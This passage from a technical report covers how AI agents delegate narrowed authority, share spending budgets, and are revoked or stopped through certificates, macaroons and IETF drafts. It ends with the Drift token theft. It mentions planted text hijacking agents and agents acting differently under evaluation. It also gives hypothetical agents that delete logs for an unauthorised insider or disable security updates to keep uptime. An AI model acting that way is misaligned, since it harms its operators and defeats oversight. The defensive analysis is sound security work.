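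B's software can trim an excessive grant, as in the table, or refuse it. Refusing seems better for agents, because a request for an action that the parent doesn't permit is either a mistake or an attack, and A should be told about it.

### SPKI: combining two signed permissions

The trimming version dates from the 1990s. Ellison (1999), in *SPKI Certificate Theory*, describes SPKI/SDSI, an experimental design from an IETF working group in which certificates grant permissions directly to keys. B's software reduces each certificate to five parts: the issuer's key, the subject's key, whether the subject may delegate, the permission and the validity period. If A certifies the parent and the parent certifies the child, B combines the two like this:

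```
(A,      parent, may delegate,     P1,      V1)
(parent, child,  may not delegate, P2,      V2)
-----------------------------------------------
(A,      child,  may not delegate, P1 ∩ P2, V1 ∩ V2)
```

The first certificate must allow delegation, and its subject must be the issuer of the second. Both intersections must also succeed. For the validity period, B takes the later start, 10:30, and the earlier end, 11:00. If the start came after the end, the chain would fail. B can handle a longer chain by adding one certificate at a time.

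SPKI also has general rules for intersecting permissions. A permission is a list, and each extra element narrows what it allows. In one of Ellison's examples, one certificate allows access to a file server and another allows access only to one directory on it, so their intersection is access to that directory. SPKI has similar rules for sets, for text that starts with a given prefix and for ranges of numbers. General-purpose software could therefore work out that "up to €100" is narrower than "up to €2,000" without knowing anything about B's orders. It can't do this with Rich Authorization Requests.

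The SPKI working group disagreed about how to limit further delegation. Some members wanted to set a number of levels, some wanted a simple yes or no, and others wanted no control at all. The group chose yes or no because people can't predict how many levels they will need. Creating a temporary key for a laptop, for example, already uses one. An issuer therefore can't use an SPKI certificate to let its agent delegate only once. It has to let the agent delegate and rely on the agent to forbid the child agent from delegating further.

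Opponents of controls on delegation argued that a person who may not delegate can still lend out the key or sign requests for someone else. This applies even more to AI agents. A child agent that can't pass on its authority can still place an order at a third agent's request, and the recipient would get a valid order from the child.

### Proxy certificates: the parent signs

Normally only a certificate authority can sign X.509 certificates. *Internet X.509 Public Key Infrastructure (PKI) Proxy Certificate Profile* (Tuecke, Welch and colleagues, 2004), a Proposed Standard, defines an exception. In its example, Steve, an engineer, wants a file transfer service to move large files overnight while his laptop is off. The service creates its own key pair and sends a request containing the public key to Steve's laptop. Steve unlocks his smartcard once, and his software signs a proxy certificate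 for the service without either side sharing its private key.

The service can now act for Steve, and it can sign further proxy certificates for the storage machines. It can't sign an ordinary certificate, so it can't create an identity unconnected to Steve's. Steve can also attach a policy that restricts the service to reading the source files and writing the destination files. An attacker who takes over the service could read the source files and write false data to the destinations, but couldn't start programs in Steve's name or change his other files. Tuecke and colleagues recommend giving proxy certificates a short lifetime to limit the damage further. The restrictions are optional, though, and a proxy certificate with no restrictions lets the service do everything Steve can.

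Proxy certificates have had more practical use than any of the agent drafts. The Globus Project introduced security software with an early version of them in 1997, and large scientific computing networks, known as grids, used that software in production. A's agent could use the same method to give a child agent a credential within moments, without contacting A's issuer, but B's software would have to recognise proxy certificates and enforce their policies.

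### Macaroons: conditions that a holder can add but not remove

*Macaroons* (Birgisson, Politz and colleagues, 2014) describes a method of attenuation without public keys. A macaroon is a token with an identifier, a list of conditions and a signature. The signature comes from HMAC, a keyed hash function that turns a key and a message into a fixed-length value. Nobody can feasibly compute that value without the key, or work out the key from the value.

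Suppose B issues a macaroon to A's agent for its ordering system. B picks a random identifier n and computes three values, starting from a secret root key K:

```
s0 = HMAC(K,  n)
s1 = HMAC(s0, "each order at most €2,000")
s2 = HMAC(s1, "before 11:00")
```

B sends the agent n, the two conditions and s2. It keeps K to itself and discards s0 and s1. To restrict a child to €100 per order, the agent uses s2 as the key for the next step:

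```
s3 = HMAC(s2, "each order at most €100")
```

The child receives n, the three conditions and s3. The agent doesn't have to ask B for anything. When the child places an order, B starts from K, repeats the calculation with the listed conditions and compares the result with s3. It then checks that the order meets every condition.

The child can add a fourth condition, using s3 as the next key. To remove the €100 condition, it would need s2, the signature from before the agent added that condition, and it can't calculate s2 from s3. If it deletes the condition from the list, B's calculation stops at s2, which doesn't match the s3 that the child presents. Changing €100 to €5,000 also produces a mismatch.

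This protection fails if the child gets hold of the parent's own macaroon, which still has s2 and lacks the €100 condition. Macaroons are bearer credentials by default, although a condition can require proof of possession.

With macaroons, nobody has to decide which of two limits is narrower, either. If the child adds "before 12:00", the list still contains "before 11:00", and B requires both to be true. In slides about macaroons, Madden (2024) describes the same rule for OAuth tokens, where the earliest expiry time applies. B refuses a request if it doesn't recognise one of the conditions, because it can't confirm that the condition is true. An old server would therefore refuse a request that carried a new kind of limit, whereas it would ignore the limit if it were in Sharif's non-critical extension.

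A condition can also require confirmation from another service. Suppose A's agent requires A's approval service to confirm the delivery address. The steps are:

1. The agent creates a fresh key. It encrypts one copy for the approval service, together with the question the service has to answer, and another copy for B, using the macaroon's current signature. Both go into the condition.
2. The child sends the approval service its copy. If someone has approved the address, the service uses the fresh key to make a second macaroon, perhaps valid for only 30 seconds.
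3. The child ties the second macaroon to the first, so that a fake website that receives it can't use it elsewhere, and sends both to B.
4. B recalculates the signature under which the agent encrypted B's copy, recovers the fresh key and checks the second macaroon.

B doesn't need a prior relationship with the approval service. But only B can verify the macaroon, because verification requires K, and anyone with K can create a macaroon with any conditions. A's gateway therefore can't check what an agent holds, and A needs a separate macaroon from every supplier. Birgisson and colleagues acknowledge that the only real advantages of macaroons over systems like SPKI are efficiency and ease of adoption. Madden gives the lack of a standard as a reason not to use them.

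### Sharif's missing link between parent and child

Sharif's draft has three rules for a child agent's certificate. Its trust level can't be higher than the parent's, its capabilities must be a subset of the parent's, and its delegation depth must be strictly lower. If the parent has a depth of 1, the child's depth has to be 0, so the child can't create children of its own. The draft has no such rule for the validity period, so an agent whose certificate lasts an hour could have a child whose certificate lasts 90 days.

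To check these rules, B has to know which agent is the parent. With a proxy certificate, the parent signs the child's certificate, so the signature identifies the parent. The Sharif draft forbids agents to sign certificates, so the issuer signs the child's certificate and the signature doesn't identify the parent. The draft instead links the child to its parent through "a delegation reference" in the child's AgentIdentity extension or through a separate ledger kept by the platform that manages the agents.

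None of the nine fields in the extension's published structure refers to a parent. Later in the draft, Sharif assigns a number to another extension that would record the whole delegation chain, but doesn't define its contents. *Agent Identity Framework* (Sharif, 2026) defines a delegation chain as the sequence of identities from the principal through each agent to the service, but doesn't specify a message format either.

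That leaves the ledger, but the draft doesn't explain how B would find or read it, and B would have to trust A's platform to name the right parent. More basically, B can't tell from the certificate that the agent is a child. The draft requires B to check the narrowing rules only when a delegation chain is present, so B treats a child that arrives without one like an agent that A created directly.

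### Children from signed templates

Trujillo (2026), in *Agent-to-Agent Trust, Identity, and Verifiable Provenance*, also forbids agents from signing certificates, but includes the parent agent's identifier in the child's certificate, which the issuer signs. Without this signed identifier, a child could claim as its parent whichever agent had the widest permissions.

A parent can create a child only from a template that A has already registered. Each template defines one agent, including its permissions, its maximum lifetime and the children it may create. Two parties sign it: the template's owner and a separate policy authority. To start the price-comparison agent, A's agent sends a request to the registry, which checks that:

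1. the parent's certificate allows it to create this particular child;
2. the child's template is still registered and nobody has disabled or revoked it;
3. the current policy for the parent still allows this child;
4. the parent holds every permission it is requesting for the child, and the request isn't empty;
5. the parent has fewer children than its maximum, and this child doesn't already have a valid certificate.

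The registry makes the final check and records the new child in one uninterrupted step, so two simultaneous requests can't both take the last available place. It then issues the child's certificate.

Trujillo warns that ordinary certificate software doesn't enforce this narrowing. It checks signatures and dates but never compares the two permission lists, so it would accept a child certificate with far more permissions than its parent. B therefore needs software that compares the lists, and Trujillo marks the extensions as critical so that other software rejects the certificate.

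The templates prevent agents from inventing their own helpers, which rules out useful helpers as well as the powerful ones a hijacked agent might invent. If A wants ten identical price-comparison agents, it has to register ten templates. No agent can create a child while the registry is down.

The draft also compares permissions more crudely than SPKI does. Two permissions match only if their text is identical, so the registry would refuse a parent that held only `order:max-2000` and tried to pass on `order:max-100`. A would have to give the parent every limit that the parent might later pass on. The draft recommends, but doesn't require, that a child's lifetime be no longer than its parent's. It is an individual draft from September 2026, and Trujillo maintains all three existing implementations.

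In Zhou's design, the parent agent signs the child agent's certificate, as in a proxy certificate. An agent may certify other agents but never a person or a company. At each link in the chain, the verifier checks that the child's request rate, permitted models and access to sensitive credentials don't exceed the parent's, and that its remaining delegation depth is lower.

### Carrying context with transaction tokens

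After an order reaches B, B's ordering system may call a stock service, which then calls a dispatch service. If each call shows only which service made it, the dispatch service can't verify whether A's agent ordered 40 bearings or an attacker who took over the stock service invented the order.

Transaction tokens, which the IETF's OAuth working group has been developing, carry that context from call to call. When the order arrives, a token service inside B creates a short-lived signed token that records who started the request and what it is for. Each service passes the token on, and the next one checks the signature and compares the request with the recorded details. An attacker who controls the stock service can't change 40 bearings to 400 in the token without invalidating the signature.

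These tokens are for services within a single organisation or other shared trust domain. They preserve the facts of a request along a chain of calls, but they don't determine how much authority A's agent may give to a child agent or keep a running total.

### How four agents can spend €40,000

Checking that each child has no more authority than its parent doesn't limit what they can do together. Suppose A's agent starts three children to buy different kinds of parts and passes its full €10,000 spending limit to each. Every check passes because no child's limit exceeds the parent's. But if B keeps a separate counter for each credential, the parent and the three children can each spend €10,000, and A could receive invoices for €40,000. They can also place 40 orders in total, although the parent's cap was ten.

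The checks compare each child's limit with the parent's limit, b:

b₁ ≤ b, b₂ ≤ b, b₃ ≤ b

A wants to limit the sum of what the parent (x₀) and the children (x₁, x₂ and x₃) actually spend:

x₀ + x₁ + x₂ + x₃ ≤ b

The first line doesn't imply the second. A parent agent that divides its work sensibly can cause this failure, even if nobody forges anything or attacks an agent.

Longer chains make it worse. If A allowed its agent to pass authority on twice, and each of the three children started three more, there would be 1 + 3 + 9 = 13 agents with a combined limit of €130,000. With k children per agent and d levels, the number of agents is 1 + k + k² + … + k^d. A depth limit fixes d but not k. Ellison made this point in 1999, noting that a limit on the depth of delegation doesn't control its width. Most of the designs still have no limit on width:

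| Design | Who creates the child's credential | Limit on depth | Limit on the number of children |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPKI | The parent | Yes or no | None |
| Proxy certificates | The parent | Optional number | None |
| Macaroons | The parent | None | None |
| Sharif | The issuer | Optional number | None |
| Zhou | The parent | Number | None |
| Trujillo | The registry | Each template lists the permitted children | Number at any one time |

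Trujillo's limit only partly controls spending. Three child agents at once can still multiply the budget, and the parent can replace each one when its certificate expires. If every new certificate starts a new counter, total spending has no fixed ceiling.

Rate limits have the same weakness. Under Zhou's rules, a parent that may make 100 requests a minute can have three children that may each make 100, so the four agents together may make 400. Zhou has the verifier assess every agent separately, so that two agents with low-level credentials can't combine them to reach something that needs a higher level. That is a sensible defence, but assessing agents one at a time can't detect that the four have together exceeded the parent's limit.

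### Splitting the budget

The parent can divide the money by keeping €2,500 and giving €2,500 to each of its three children. It could divide the ten orders into three, three, two and two. B can then keep four separate counters, and the total can't exceed €10,000. The agents don't need to contact each other or a central service when they buy something.

As with separate quotas for B's two ordering systems, one child may run out of money while the others have plenty left. The parent could take back a child's unused money, but only after making sure that none of the child's payments is still on its way. Otherwise the agents could overspend, as in Zhu and Wang's lost-message example.

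Someone other than the parent also has to check how the budget is divided. An attacker who controls the parent can give €10,000 to every child, and B will see nothing wrong in any single chain. A's issuer could prevent this by subtracting each grant from the parent's balance before signing the child's credential. This would suit designs like Sharif's and Trujillo's, where the issuer is involved anyway, although neither includes such a step. With SPKI, proxy certificates and macaroons, the parent creates the child's credential alone, so nobody else sees how the budget is divided.

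### Sharing one counter

B can instead count all four agents' orders against the permission that A originally gave the parent. Any of the agents can then use the money, but B refuses any order that would take their total above €10,000. B's systems have to share one running total, and check it and reserve the money in a single step, as they would for one agent with two ways to order.

B also has to recognise that the four credentials belong together. Macaroons make this easy because every macaroon derived from the original carries the same identifier n, which B can use to find the right counter. With SPKI, B can follow the chain back to A's original certificate, and with Trujillo's design it can follow the parent identifiers. With Sharif's design, B would need the platform's ledger. Without it, B could only count everything against A's customer account, which would mix this budget with those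 of A's other agents.

If a shared counter fails, all four agents stop. A shared counter also lets one hijacked child spend the entire €10,000 before the others have bought anything. A can reduce that risk by also giving each child its own ceiling, say €4,000. B checks both limits, so a hijacked child can spend at most €4,000 and all the agents together can spend no more than €10,000, even though the ceilings add up to more than that.

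### Issuing a grant for each order

When the children buy from several suppliers, B's counter can't enforce their shared budget, because B can't see what they spend elsewhere. A can run a budget service that issues single-use grants. To place an order for €1,800, a child asks the service for a grant that names the supplier, the goods and the amount. The service subtracts €1,800 from the shared budget and signs the grant. B accepts the grant once and only for that order, as with Santos-Grueiro's reservations.

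Macaroons could enforce this through a condition that requires another service's confirmation. Before giving the macaroon to its agent, A would add a condition that A's budget service must approve each order. Every child would inherit this condition and be unable to remove it. The budget service would approve an order by issuing a second macaroon that names that exact order, and B would have to refuse this second macaroon if a child presented it again.

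This method needs an extra exchange for every order, and the child agents can't buy anything while A's budget service is down. B has to store a record of each used grant at least until it expires. Unused grants also tie up money. If a child agent requests five grants of €2,000 while it decides between suppliers, the other agents can't buy anything until some of those grants expire.

For purchases from B alone, a shared counter with a ceiling for each child seems best, because B needs a reliable running total anyway. For purchases from several suppliers, A has to do the counting itself, and single-use grants let it keep one budget without dividing it in advance.

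Many child agents don't need to spend money. The price-comparison agent could look up prices and leave even buying samples to its parent, so that only one agent would draw on the budget. But if planted text makes the child report that the most expensive bearings are the cheapest, the parent may still order them with its own valid credential. Narrowing the child's authority doesn't stop its reports from misleading the parent, so the parent's own limits still have to be low enough to contain the loss.

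## Expiry and revocation

A credential's spending limits cap how much money can be lost if it is stolen or hijacked, and its lifetime caps how long anyone can use it. If A notices the misuse before the credential expires, A can also revoke it, but B will keep accepting orders until B learns of the revocation.

The exposure window is the time from the start of the misuse until the credential stops working:

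exposure window = min(L, D + P)

L is the credential's remaining life when the misuse starts. D is the time A takes to detect the misuse and revoke the credential. P is the time the revocation takes to reach every service that checks the credential.

Suppose a thief copies the agent's private key just after A has issued a one-hour credential. A notices and revokes the credential after 10 minutes, but B reuses each answer about a credential's status for up to 5 minutes, so the thief can use the credential for up to 15 minutes. If A takes two hours to notice, the credential has already expired and revoking it has no effect.

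| Remaining life | Time to detection | B reuses status answers for | Exposure window |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 10 minutes | 5 minutes | 15 minutes |
| 1 hour | 2 hours | 5 minutes | 1 hour |
| 90 days | 10 minutes | 5 minutes | 15 minutes |
| 90 days | 2 hours | 5 minutes | 2 hours 5 minutes |
| 90 days | Nobody notices | 5 minutes | 90 days |

A short credential lifetime makes no difference if A detects the theft quickly, but matters a great deal if A doesn't. Even in 15 minutes, an agent can place ten orders and spend the whole €10,000, so a short lifetime mainly prevents further losses under later credentials.

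The formula also assumes that the attacker can't renew the credential. That is reasonable if a thief has copied the key, but not if planted text is steering A's genuine agent, which will still receive a new certificate every hour. If A also issues a new €10,000 permission each hour, a hijack that goes unnoticed for a day could cost €240,000. Kasselman and colleagues want issuers to reassess an agent's software and surroundings at each renewal. This could catch a modified program, but probably not planted text.

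### Choosing a lifetime

Sharif recommends lifetimes that depend on how long the agent will run:

- 1 to 24 hours for an agent with a single task
- 7 to 30 days for an agent that lasts for a session
- 90 to 365 days for a persistent agent

Sharif's sample certificate for a procurement agent lasts a full year. A short-lived certificate is enough even for a persistent agent, because the agent's platform can keep renewing it, as SPIRE does and as Sharif recommends. It would be safer for A to treat its purchasing agent's work as a series of one-hour tasks, each with its own certificate.

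Very short token lifetimes depend on accurate clocks. The Coalition for Secure AI recommends that tokens for delegated authority last seconds to minutes. Sharif allows relying parties a tolerance of up to 5 minutes for differences between clocks. A relying party that used all of it would accept a 30-second token for five and a half minutes.

### Revocation lists and online checks

An issuer of X.509 certificates can publish a revocation list, a signed list of the serial numbers of certificates it has withdrawn. B downloads the list periodically and looks up each agent's certificate in its own copy. B doesn't need a connection to the issuer when an order arrives, but it won't know about a revocation until it downloads the next list, which could take a day if the issuer publishes daily.

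*X.509 Internet Public Key Infrastructure Online Certificate Status Protocol* (Santesson, Myers and colleagues, 2013) specifies the Online Certificate Status Protocol (OCSP), which lets B check the status of one certificate at a time. B sends the certificate's serial number to the issuer's status service, which returns a signed answer that the certificate is good, revoked or unknown.

Each answer can remain valid for some time after the service signs it. *OCSP Nonce Extension* (Sahni, 2020) points out that an old answer that has not expired can make a revoked certificate look valid. B can prevent this by including a fresh random number, called a nonce, in its question and requiring the same number in the signed answer. *Online Certificate Status Protocol (OCSP) Nonce Extension* (Sharma, 2024) updates the rules for these numbers.

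The service can't prepare answers with nonces in advance, so it has to sign a new answer for every question. Sharif advises relying parties to check the status at every interaction, because an agent can do a lot of damage between checks. If A had 1,000 agents that each made 100 requests an hour, its status service would have to answer about 28 questions a second. Ito, Wilson and colleagues, in *The Lightweight Online Certificate Status Protocol (OCSP) Profile for High-Volume Environments*, define a version of OCSP that needs less bandwidth and processing.

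Sharif also recommends that issuers update the status service within 60 seconds of a revocation. If B checks the service for each order, it would therefore start refusing the thief's orders about a minute after A revoked the certificate. If B reuses answers for 5 minutes, this could take 6 minutes, which extends the 15-minute window in the example to 16 minutes.

Sharif's draft also allows stapling, in which the agent fetches a recent signed answer from the status service and sends it with its certificate, so B doesn't have to contact the service. But a thief can keep stapling the last good answer until it expires, so stapled answers need to expire quickly too.

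### Letting credentials expire instead

Kasselman and colleagues describe short-lived credentials as an alternative to explicit revocation. To end the agent's access, A stops renewing its certificate, and B needs only a clock and the issuer's public key to enforce the expiry. The IETF's WIMSE working group had adopted their draft by September 2026.

Without revocation, the exposure window is the time left before the credential expires. To guarantee the 15-minute window from the example, A would have to issue 15-minute credentials, which means 96 renewals a day for each agent. The 15-minute limit would then hold even if nobody detected the theft.

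Automatic renewal prevents outages caused by someone forgetting to renew a certificate. Kasselman and colleagues write that this approach removes the risk of downtime from expired credentials, but the agents now depend on the issuer throughout the day. If an agent renews its one-hour certificate when 30 minutes remain, it can survive an issuer outage of up to 30 minutes. A longer outage would stop all of A's agents within the hour.

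### When the status service is down

| Method | What it needs from the network | What happens in an outage |
|---|---|---|
| Revocation list | B downloads the list periodically | B uses its last copy until that expires |
| Online check | B contacts the status service, or the agent staples an answer | B uses a stored answer if it has one, and otherwise accepts or refuses orders without an answer |
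| Short lifetime | The agent contacts the issuer for each renewal | The agent works until its current credential expires |

If B accepts orders without an answer from A's status service, a thief who blocks B's connection to the service can keep using a revoked certificate. Sharif requires relying parties to refuse a request if any check fails, including the revocation check. Under this policy, called failing closed, an outage at the status service stops A's purchasing even when nothing is wrong with the agent.

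B can reduce this problem by keeping a recent revocation list as a backup, since Sharif accepts either method. For highly capable agents, the Coalition for Secure AI requires gateways to fail closed but have a safe fallback, such as asking a person to approve each action. During an outage, B could let the agent look up prices but hold its orders until an employee confirmed them with A.

A one-hour credential with a fresh status check for each order seems best for A and B. If the credential is stolen, the check limits the damage once A notices, and the expiry limits it even if A never does.

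### A stop address that must fail closed

When a certificate is revoked, relying parties should refuse the agent, but the agent can keep running. The optional `killSwitchURI` field in Sharif's certificate gives an address for stopping it, to which someone sends a signed request with the certificate's serial number. The platform that manages the agent must then halt it immediately and record who asked, when and why. The agent needs a new certificate to resume work.

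The stop address has no effect on a thief who uses a copy of the agent's key on another machine. To block the thief, the issuer has to revoke the certificate and B has to learn of the revocation. Sharif only recommends that the platform notify the issuer after a stop, but A should make this notification automatic.

If the stop address is unreachable, the platform must treat the agent as revoked. Otherwise, an attacker who controlled the agent could keep it running by blocking the address. But this rule also lets anyone who can block the address halt an agent that hasn't been compromised. The address is in the certificate that the agent shows to every service, and may also be in public logs, so a competitor could flood it with traffic and stop A's purchasing without stealing a key. The address in Sharif's sample certificate doesn't name a particular agent, and if a platform used one address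 for all its agents, a single attack could halt them all.

Sharif recommends making the address highly available and hosting it separately from the agent. His draft doesn't specify how often the platform should test the address or how long it must be unreachable before the agent stops. Under a strict reading, a single failed connection could halt the agent. The draft also doesn't specify whether the agent may resume once the address is reachable again.

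Forging a stop request is harder than blocking the address, because the request needs a valid signature. But someone who stole an authorised person's signing key could halt one agent after another, and each would need a new certificate. The draft doesn't specify who may sign these requests, so A has to decide. For agents at trust level 4, Sharif also allows a hardware device with a physical stop control, which would be harder to misuse remotely.

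Failing closed suits a purchasing agent, because a false stop delays some bearings, while a hijacked agent can spend €10,000 an hour. It is less suitable for an agent that controls a factory's cooling, where a sudden halt could itself cause damage.

### Revoking a parent and its children

If A revokes the purchasing agent's credential at 10:40, a price-comparison agent created by the purchasing agent may still hold a credential that is valid until 11:00. Whether B accepts the next order from this child agent depends on the design. With SPKI or proxy certificates, B can check every certificate in the chain and refuse the child because its parent's certificate is no longer valid. With macaroons, B can block the identifier that the parent and all its children share.

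Stopping a child agent along with its parent is harder when the issuer signs each child's certificate directly. Sharif recommends checking that no certificate in the delegation chain is revoked, but his draft doesn't give B a reliable way to find the parent. A child with a 90-day certificate could therefore keep working for months after A had shut down its parent.

OAuth has a similar gap. Chen and Su (2026) point out in *OAuth 2.0 Agent Authorization Explicit Revocation* that the OAuth revocation standard handles one token at a time. If A revokes a parent agent's token, the tokens of its sub-agents stay valid, and A can't revoke all of an agent's tokens by giving the agent's identifier. They also object that the success message doesn't confirm what the server has revoked. Chen and Su work for China Mobile, and their proposal to add these functions is an individual draft.

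*Global Token Revocation* (Parecki, 2026) proposes a single request that tells an authorisation server to revoke all of a user's tokens. This would help if an attacker took over an employee's account and the agents that used it. It would also log the employee out everywhere, which is another reason to give agents their own identities.

Sato (2026) claims in *Multi-Agent Delegation in Sovereign Object Systems* that no protocol today ensures that anyone can know whether sub-agents lose their authority immediately when someone revokes the coordinating agent. This is too pessimistic for a single supplier that checks the whole delegation chain on every order, but closer to the truth when the sub-agents buy from several suppliers that each store the results of earlier checks.

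The Coalition for Secure AI recommends that revoking a delegation should also invalidate every delegation derived from it, through either a central service or messages to the services concerned. A can do this with any design if it keeps a register of which agent created which. It first blocks the creation of new child agents, so that a hijacked parent can't create more, and then revokes each descendant separately.

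### Telling other services about a revocation

An event feed lets A's identity system send B a message when something changes, whereas status checks require B to ask. The OpenID Foundation (2025), a standards body for digital identity, approved three final specifications for such feeds in September 2025. The Shared Signals Framework covers how the messages are delivered, and two profiles cover what they contain.

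The more relevant profile for agents is CAEP, which Cappalli and Tulshibagwale (2025), in *OpenID Continuous Access Evaluation Profile 1.0*, designed for both human and robotic users. A could use four of its message types:

- `credential-change` can report that A has revoked a certificate and give its issuer and serial number.
- `session-revoked` tells B to end a session that is already open.
- `token-claims-change` gives a new value for something stated in a token, such as an order limit that A has cut from €2,000 to €500.
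- `risk-level-change` reports that A now considers the risk low, medium or high.

Kasselman and colleagues recommend these feeds for agents. After receiving a revocation notice, B must stop using any stored token or decision that is no longer valid. P could then fall from minutes to seconds if the notice arrives.

Companies first tested their products against the final versions in October 2025, according to the OpenID Foundation's *Top firms test interoperability of final SSF and CAEP* (2025). *CAEP Interoperability Profile 1.0* (Tulshibagwale, Deshpande and Schreiber, 2026) specifies which features every product should support so that one company's feed works with another's software. The profile isn't final. Public review began in July, but on 15 September the working group decided to revise the text and start the review again, according to the OpenID Foundation's *Public Review Period for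 Proposed OpenID CAEP Interoperability Profile Final Specification* (2026). The two review periods and the vote take 89 days, so approval is unlikely before mid-December.

The feeds also need some work to fully suit agents. In the OpenID Foundation's *Call notes* (2025), one participant wanted messages to identify both the agent and the person or organisation it was working for. B could then block one employee's use of a shared agent without blocking everyone else's.

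If a feed goes quiet, B can't tell whether nothing has changed or the connection has broken, so it still needs expiry dates and, for larger orders, status checks. *Portable Revocation Statements for Action-Bound Authorization Artifacts* (Schrock, 2026) proposes signed revocation statements that B could verify offline, but someone still has to deliver them. In a federation, news of a revocation may have to pass through several organisations.

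### Orders that B has already accepted

Revocation stops the next order but doesn't undo the last one. If B shipped 40 bearings at 10:50 and learned of the revocation at 10:55, the bearings are still on the lorry. (Santos-Grueiro's reservations deal with the much shorter gap between checking a permission and saving the order.)

B can keep some orders reversible by delaying dispatch. If the exposure window is 15 minutes and B holds every order from A's agent for 20 minutes, B can cancel all the orders the thief placed. This works only if A detects the misuse within the time it planned for. The delay doesn't help with actions that take effect immediately, such as sending confidential prices to a stranger.

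During the window, a hijacked agent might also have saved a new default address in A's account or created an API key, and revoking the agent's certificate doesn't remove either. A and B need to search their logs for all such changes and reverse them before A gives the agent a new credential.

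## Why these credentials limit damage rather than prove trustworthiness

Spending limits, expiry dates and revocation are precautions against an agent that has a valid credential and does harm anyway. They are needed largely because no certificate can show that an agent will behave well, since an issuer can only vouch for what it can check.

### What an issuer can and can't check

A valid signature shows that a statement came unaltered from the holder of the issuer's key, but not that the statement is true. If A's issuer signs a certificate that calls an agent "trusted", B learns only that the issuer chose that word.

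Before signing a credential, the issuer can check the agent's key, look up its owner in a company register and hash its list of tools. But the issuer can only predict how the model will behave later, such as when it reads a product description that an attacker wrote after the credential was signed.

A properly certified agent can act badly without anyone forging a signature or stealing a key. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies describe a hypothetical agent that installs security patches and can write to any file on a company's devices. An insider asks it to apply a patch and also clean up the firewall logs. The insider isn't in the IT group that should give such orders, but the agent's permissions cover both tasks, so it installs the patch and deletes the logs. Checking the agent's identity would not have prevented the deletion, but limiting its permissions to installing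 patches would have.

This can happen without an attacker too. In another of the agencies' examples, an agent that has to maximise a system's uptime turns off security updates because they require restarts.

Companies that sell identity checks have noticed the same gap. At a 2026 conference covered by Biometric Update, the chief technology officer of iProov discussed agents that can show a valid passkey login even though nobody has verified what they specifically intend to do.

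### Why testing doesn't settle the question

An issuer could test an agent's behaviour before certifying it. Suppose the issuer shows the agent 1,000 product descriptions with planted instructions, and the agent ignores all the instructions. By the formula that Zhou uses for replay checks, the issuer can be 95% confident that the agent would obey the instructions in no more than about 0.3% of similar descriptions. To lower that limit to 0.01%, the issuer would need about 30,000 tests without a failure. Even at that rate, an agent that read 10,000 such descriptions a day could obey planted instructions about once a day.

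The bigger problem is the word "similar", because attackers choose their text deliberately. They can try one wording after another until something works, then plant it on every page the agent is likely to read. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners add that agents may behave differently during evaluation and that small changes in wording can alter the results of existing tests. They warn that such weaknesses make it nearly impossible to validate an agent's security reliably.

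Tests are still useful for comparing agents. Without AgentCap's protection, GPT-5.4 followed planted instructions less often than GPT-4o, so A would have a good reason to prefer the newer model. But these tests measure how often an attack works, and A also needs to know how much damage a successful attack can do.

Let p be the chance that the agent goes wrong in a given hour, and C the most it can then cost A. The average loss per hour is at most

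p × C

If p is 1 in 1,000 and C is €10,000, the average loss is €10 an hour. Testing and better training can reduce p, while the credential's limits reduce C. A can choose C but can only estimate p, and an attacker who finds text that manipulates the agent can push p close to 1. The average loss would then be close to €10,000 an hour, but A still couldn't lose more than €10,000 in any one hour.

### The ceiling for A's agent

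The value of C depends on which of A's terms B actually enforces.

| What B enforces | Most the agent can spend in an hour |
|---|---|
| Nothing, because the agent uses an ordinary API key | No limit from the credential |
| €2,000 per order | €720,000, at one order every ten seconds |
| €2,000 per order and ten orders | €20,000 |
| €2,000 per order, ten orders and €10,000 in total | €10,000 |

With the API key, only A's credit with B or B's stock of parts would stop the agent. The second row is for 360 orders of €2,000 each. In the third row, the ceiling is 10 orders of €2,000, or €20,000, and a working limit on total spending lowers that to €10,000.

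If B lost its record of earlier orders and kept accepting new ones, the ceiling would jump from €10,000 to €720,000.

The €10,000 budget applies to one credential. Each child agent with a copy of the budget can spend up to another €10,000, and if A issues a new permission every hour, the agent can spend that much again each hour until the exposure window ends.

The rule on new addresses affects how much of the money A can recover, though it doesn't lower the ceiling. Without a person's approval, the parts can go only to addresses that A already uses. If B accepts returns for a 15% fee, A could return €10,000 of unwanted bearings for €1,500 and some warehouse work. If an attacker could redirect the delivery, A would lose the full €10,000.

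### The Drift theft of August 2025

Drift is an AI chat agent for sales teams, made by Salesloft. Many customers connected it to Salesforce, where they keep records of their own clients, and Drift used OAuth tokens to access those records.

Google's investigators, Larsen, Lin and colleagues (2025), report in *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* that thieves obtained the tokens and used them from about 8 to 18 August 2025. The thieves counted the records of each kind in a customer's account and then exported large volumes of data. One of their queries was for up to 10,000 customer support cases. They then searched the stolen data for passwords, Amazon cloud keys and tokens for Snowflake, a data storage service.

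On 20 August, Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's tokens for Salesforce. Google later found that the thieves had also used tokens from Drift's email connection to read messages in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts.

Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations. Larry Kovalsky, an engineering director at the security company Netskope, has since written that the attackers took data from more than 700, a stronger claim than Google's.

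The thieves used Drift's tokens from other computers, and nothing in Google's account suggests that they needed Drift's AI model or that it misbehaved. The case is therefore evidence about stolen credentials, with little bearing on how well limits contain an agent that someone has deceived.

Several limits would probably have reduced the damage:

- **Where the tokens work.** Larsen and colleagues list 20 network addresses linked to the thieves, and 18 of them belong to Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. A condition that the tokens work only from Salesloft's own servers would have blocked those 18.
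- **Proof of possession.** A copied token would have been useless without the matching private key. But the thieves had access to Salesloft's development platform between March and June, according to McDermott's *Salesloft Drift supply chain attack leads to widespread data theft*, an alert from a law firm. They might have copied the keys as well, unless Salesloft kept them in secure hardware.
- **Narrower permissions.** Kovalsky writes that the tokens carried broad access that people rarely reviewed. A chat agent may need to look up the client it is talking to, but it hardly needs to export 10,000 support cases. At a limit of 100 records an hour, that one query would have taken more than four days.
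- **A fixed lifetime.** If the thieves took the tokens by the end of June, a 30-day lifetime would have made them useless before 8 August. The lifetime would have to cover the refresh tokens too, because these let their holder obtain new access tokens.

Neither a certificate describing Drift's model and tools nor a perfect score on a test of its behaviour would have helped, because the thieves bypassed the agent. Revoking the tokens stopped further exports but couldn't recover the data. Any password in the stolen records kept working until its owner changed it.

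### What government agencies recommend

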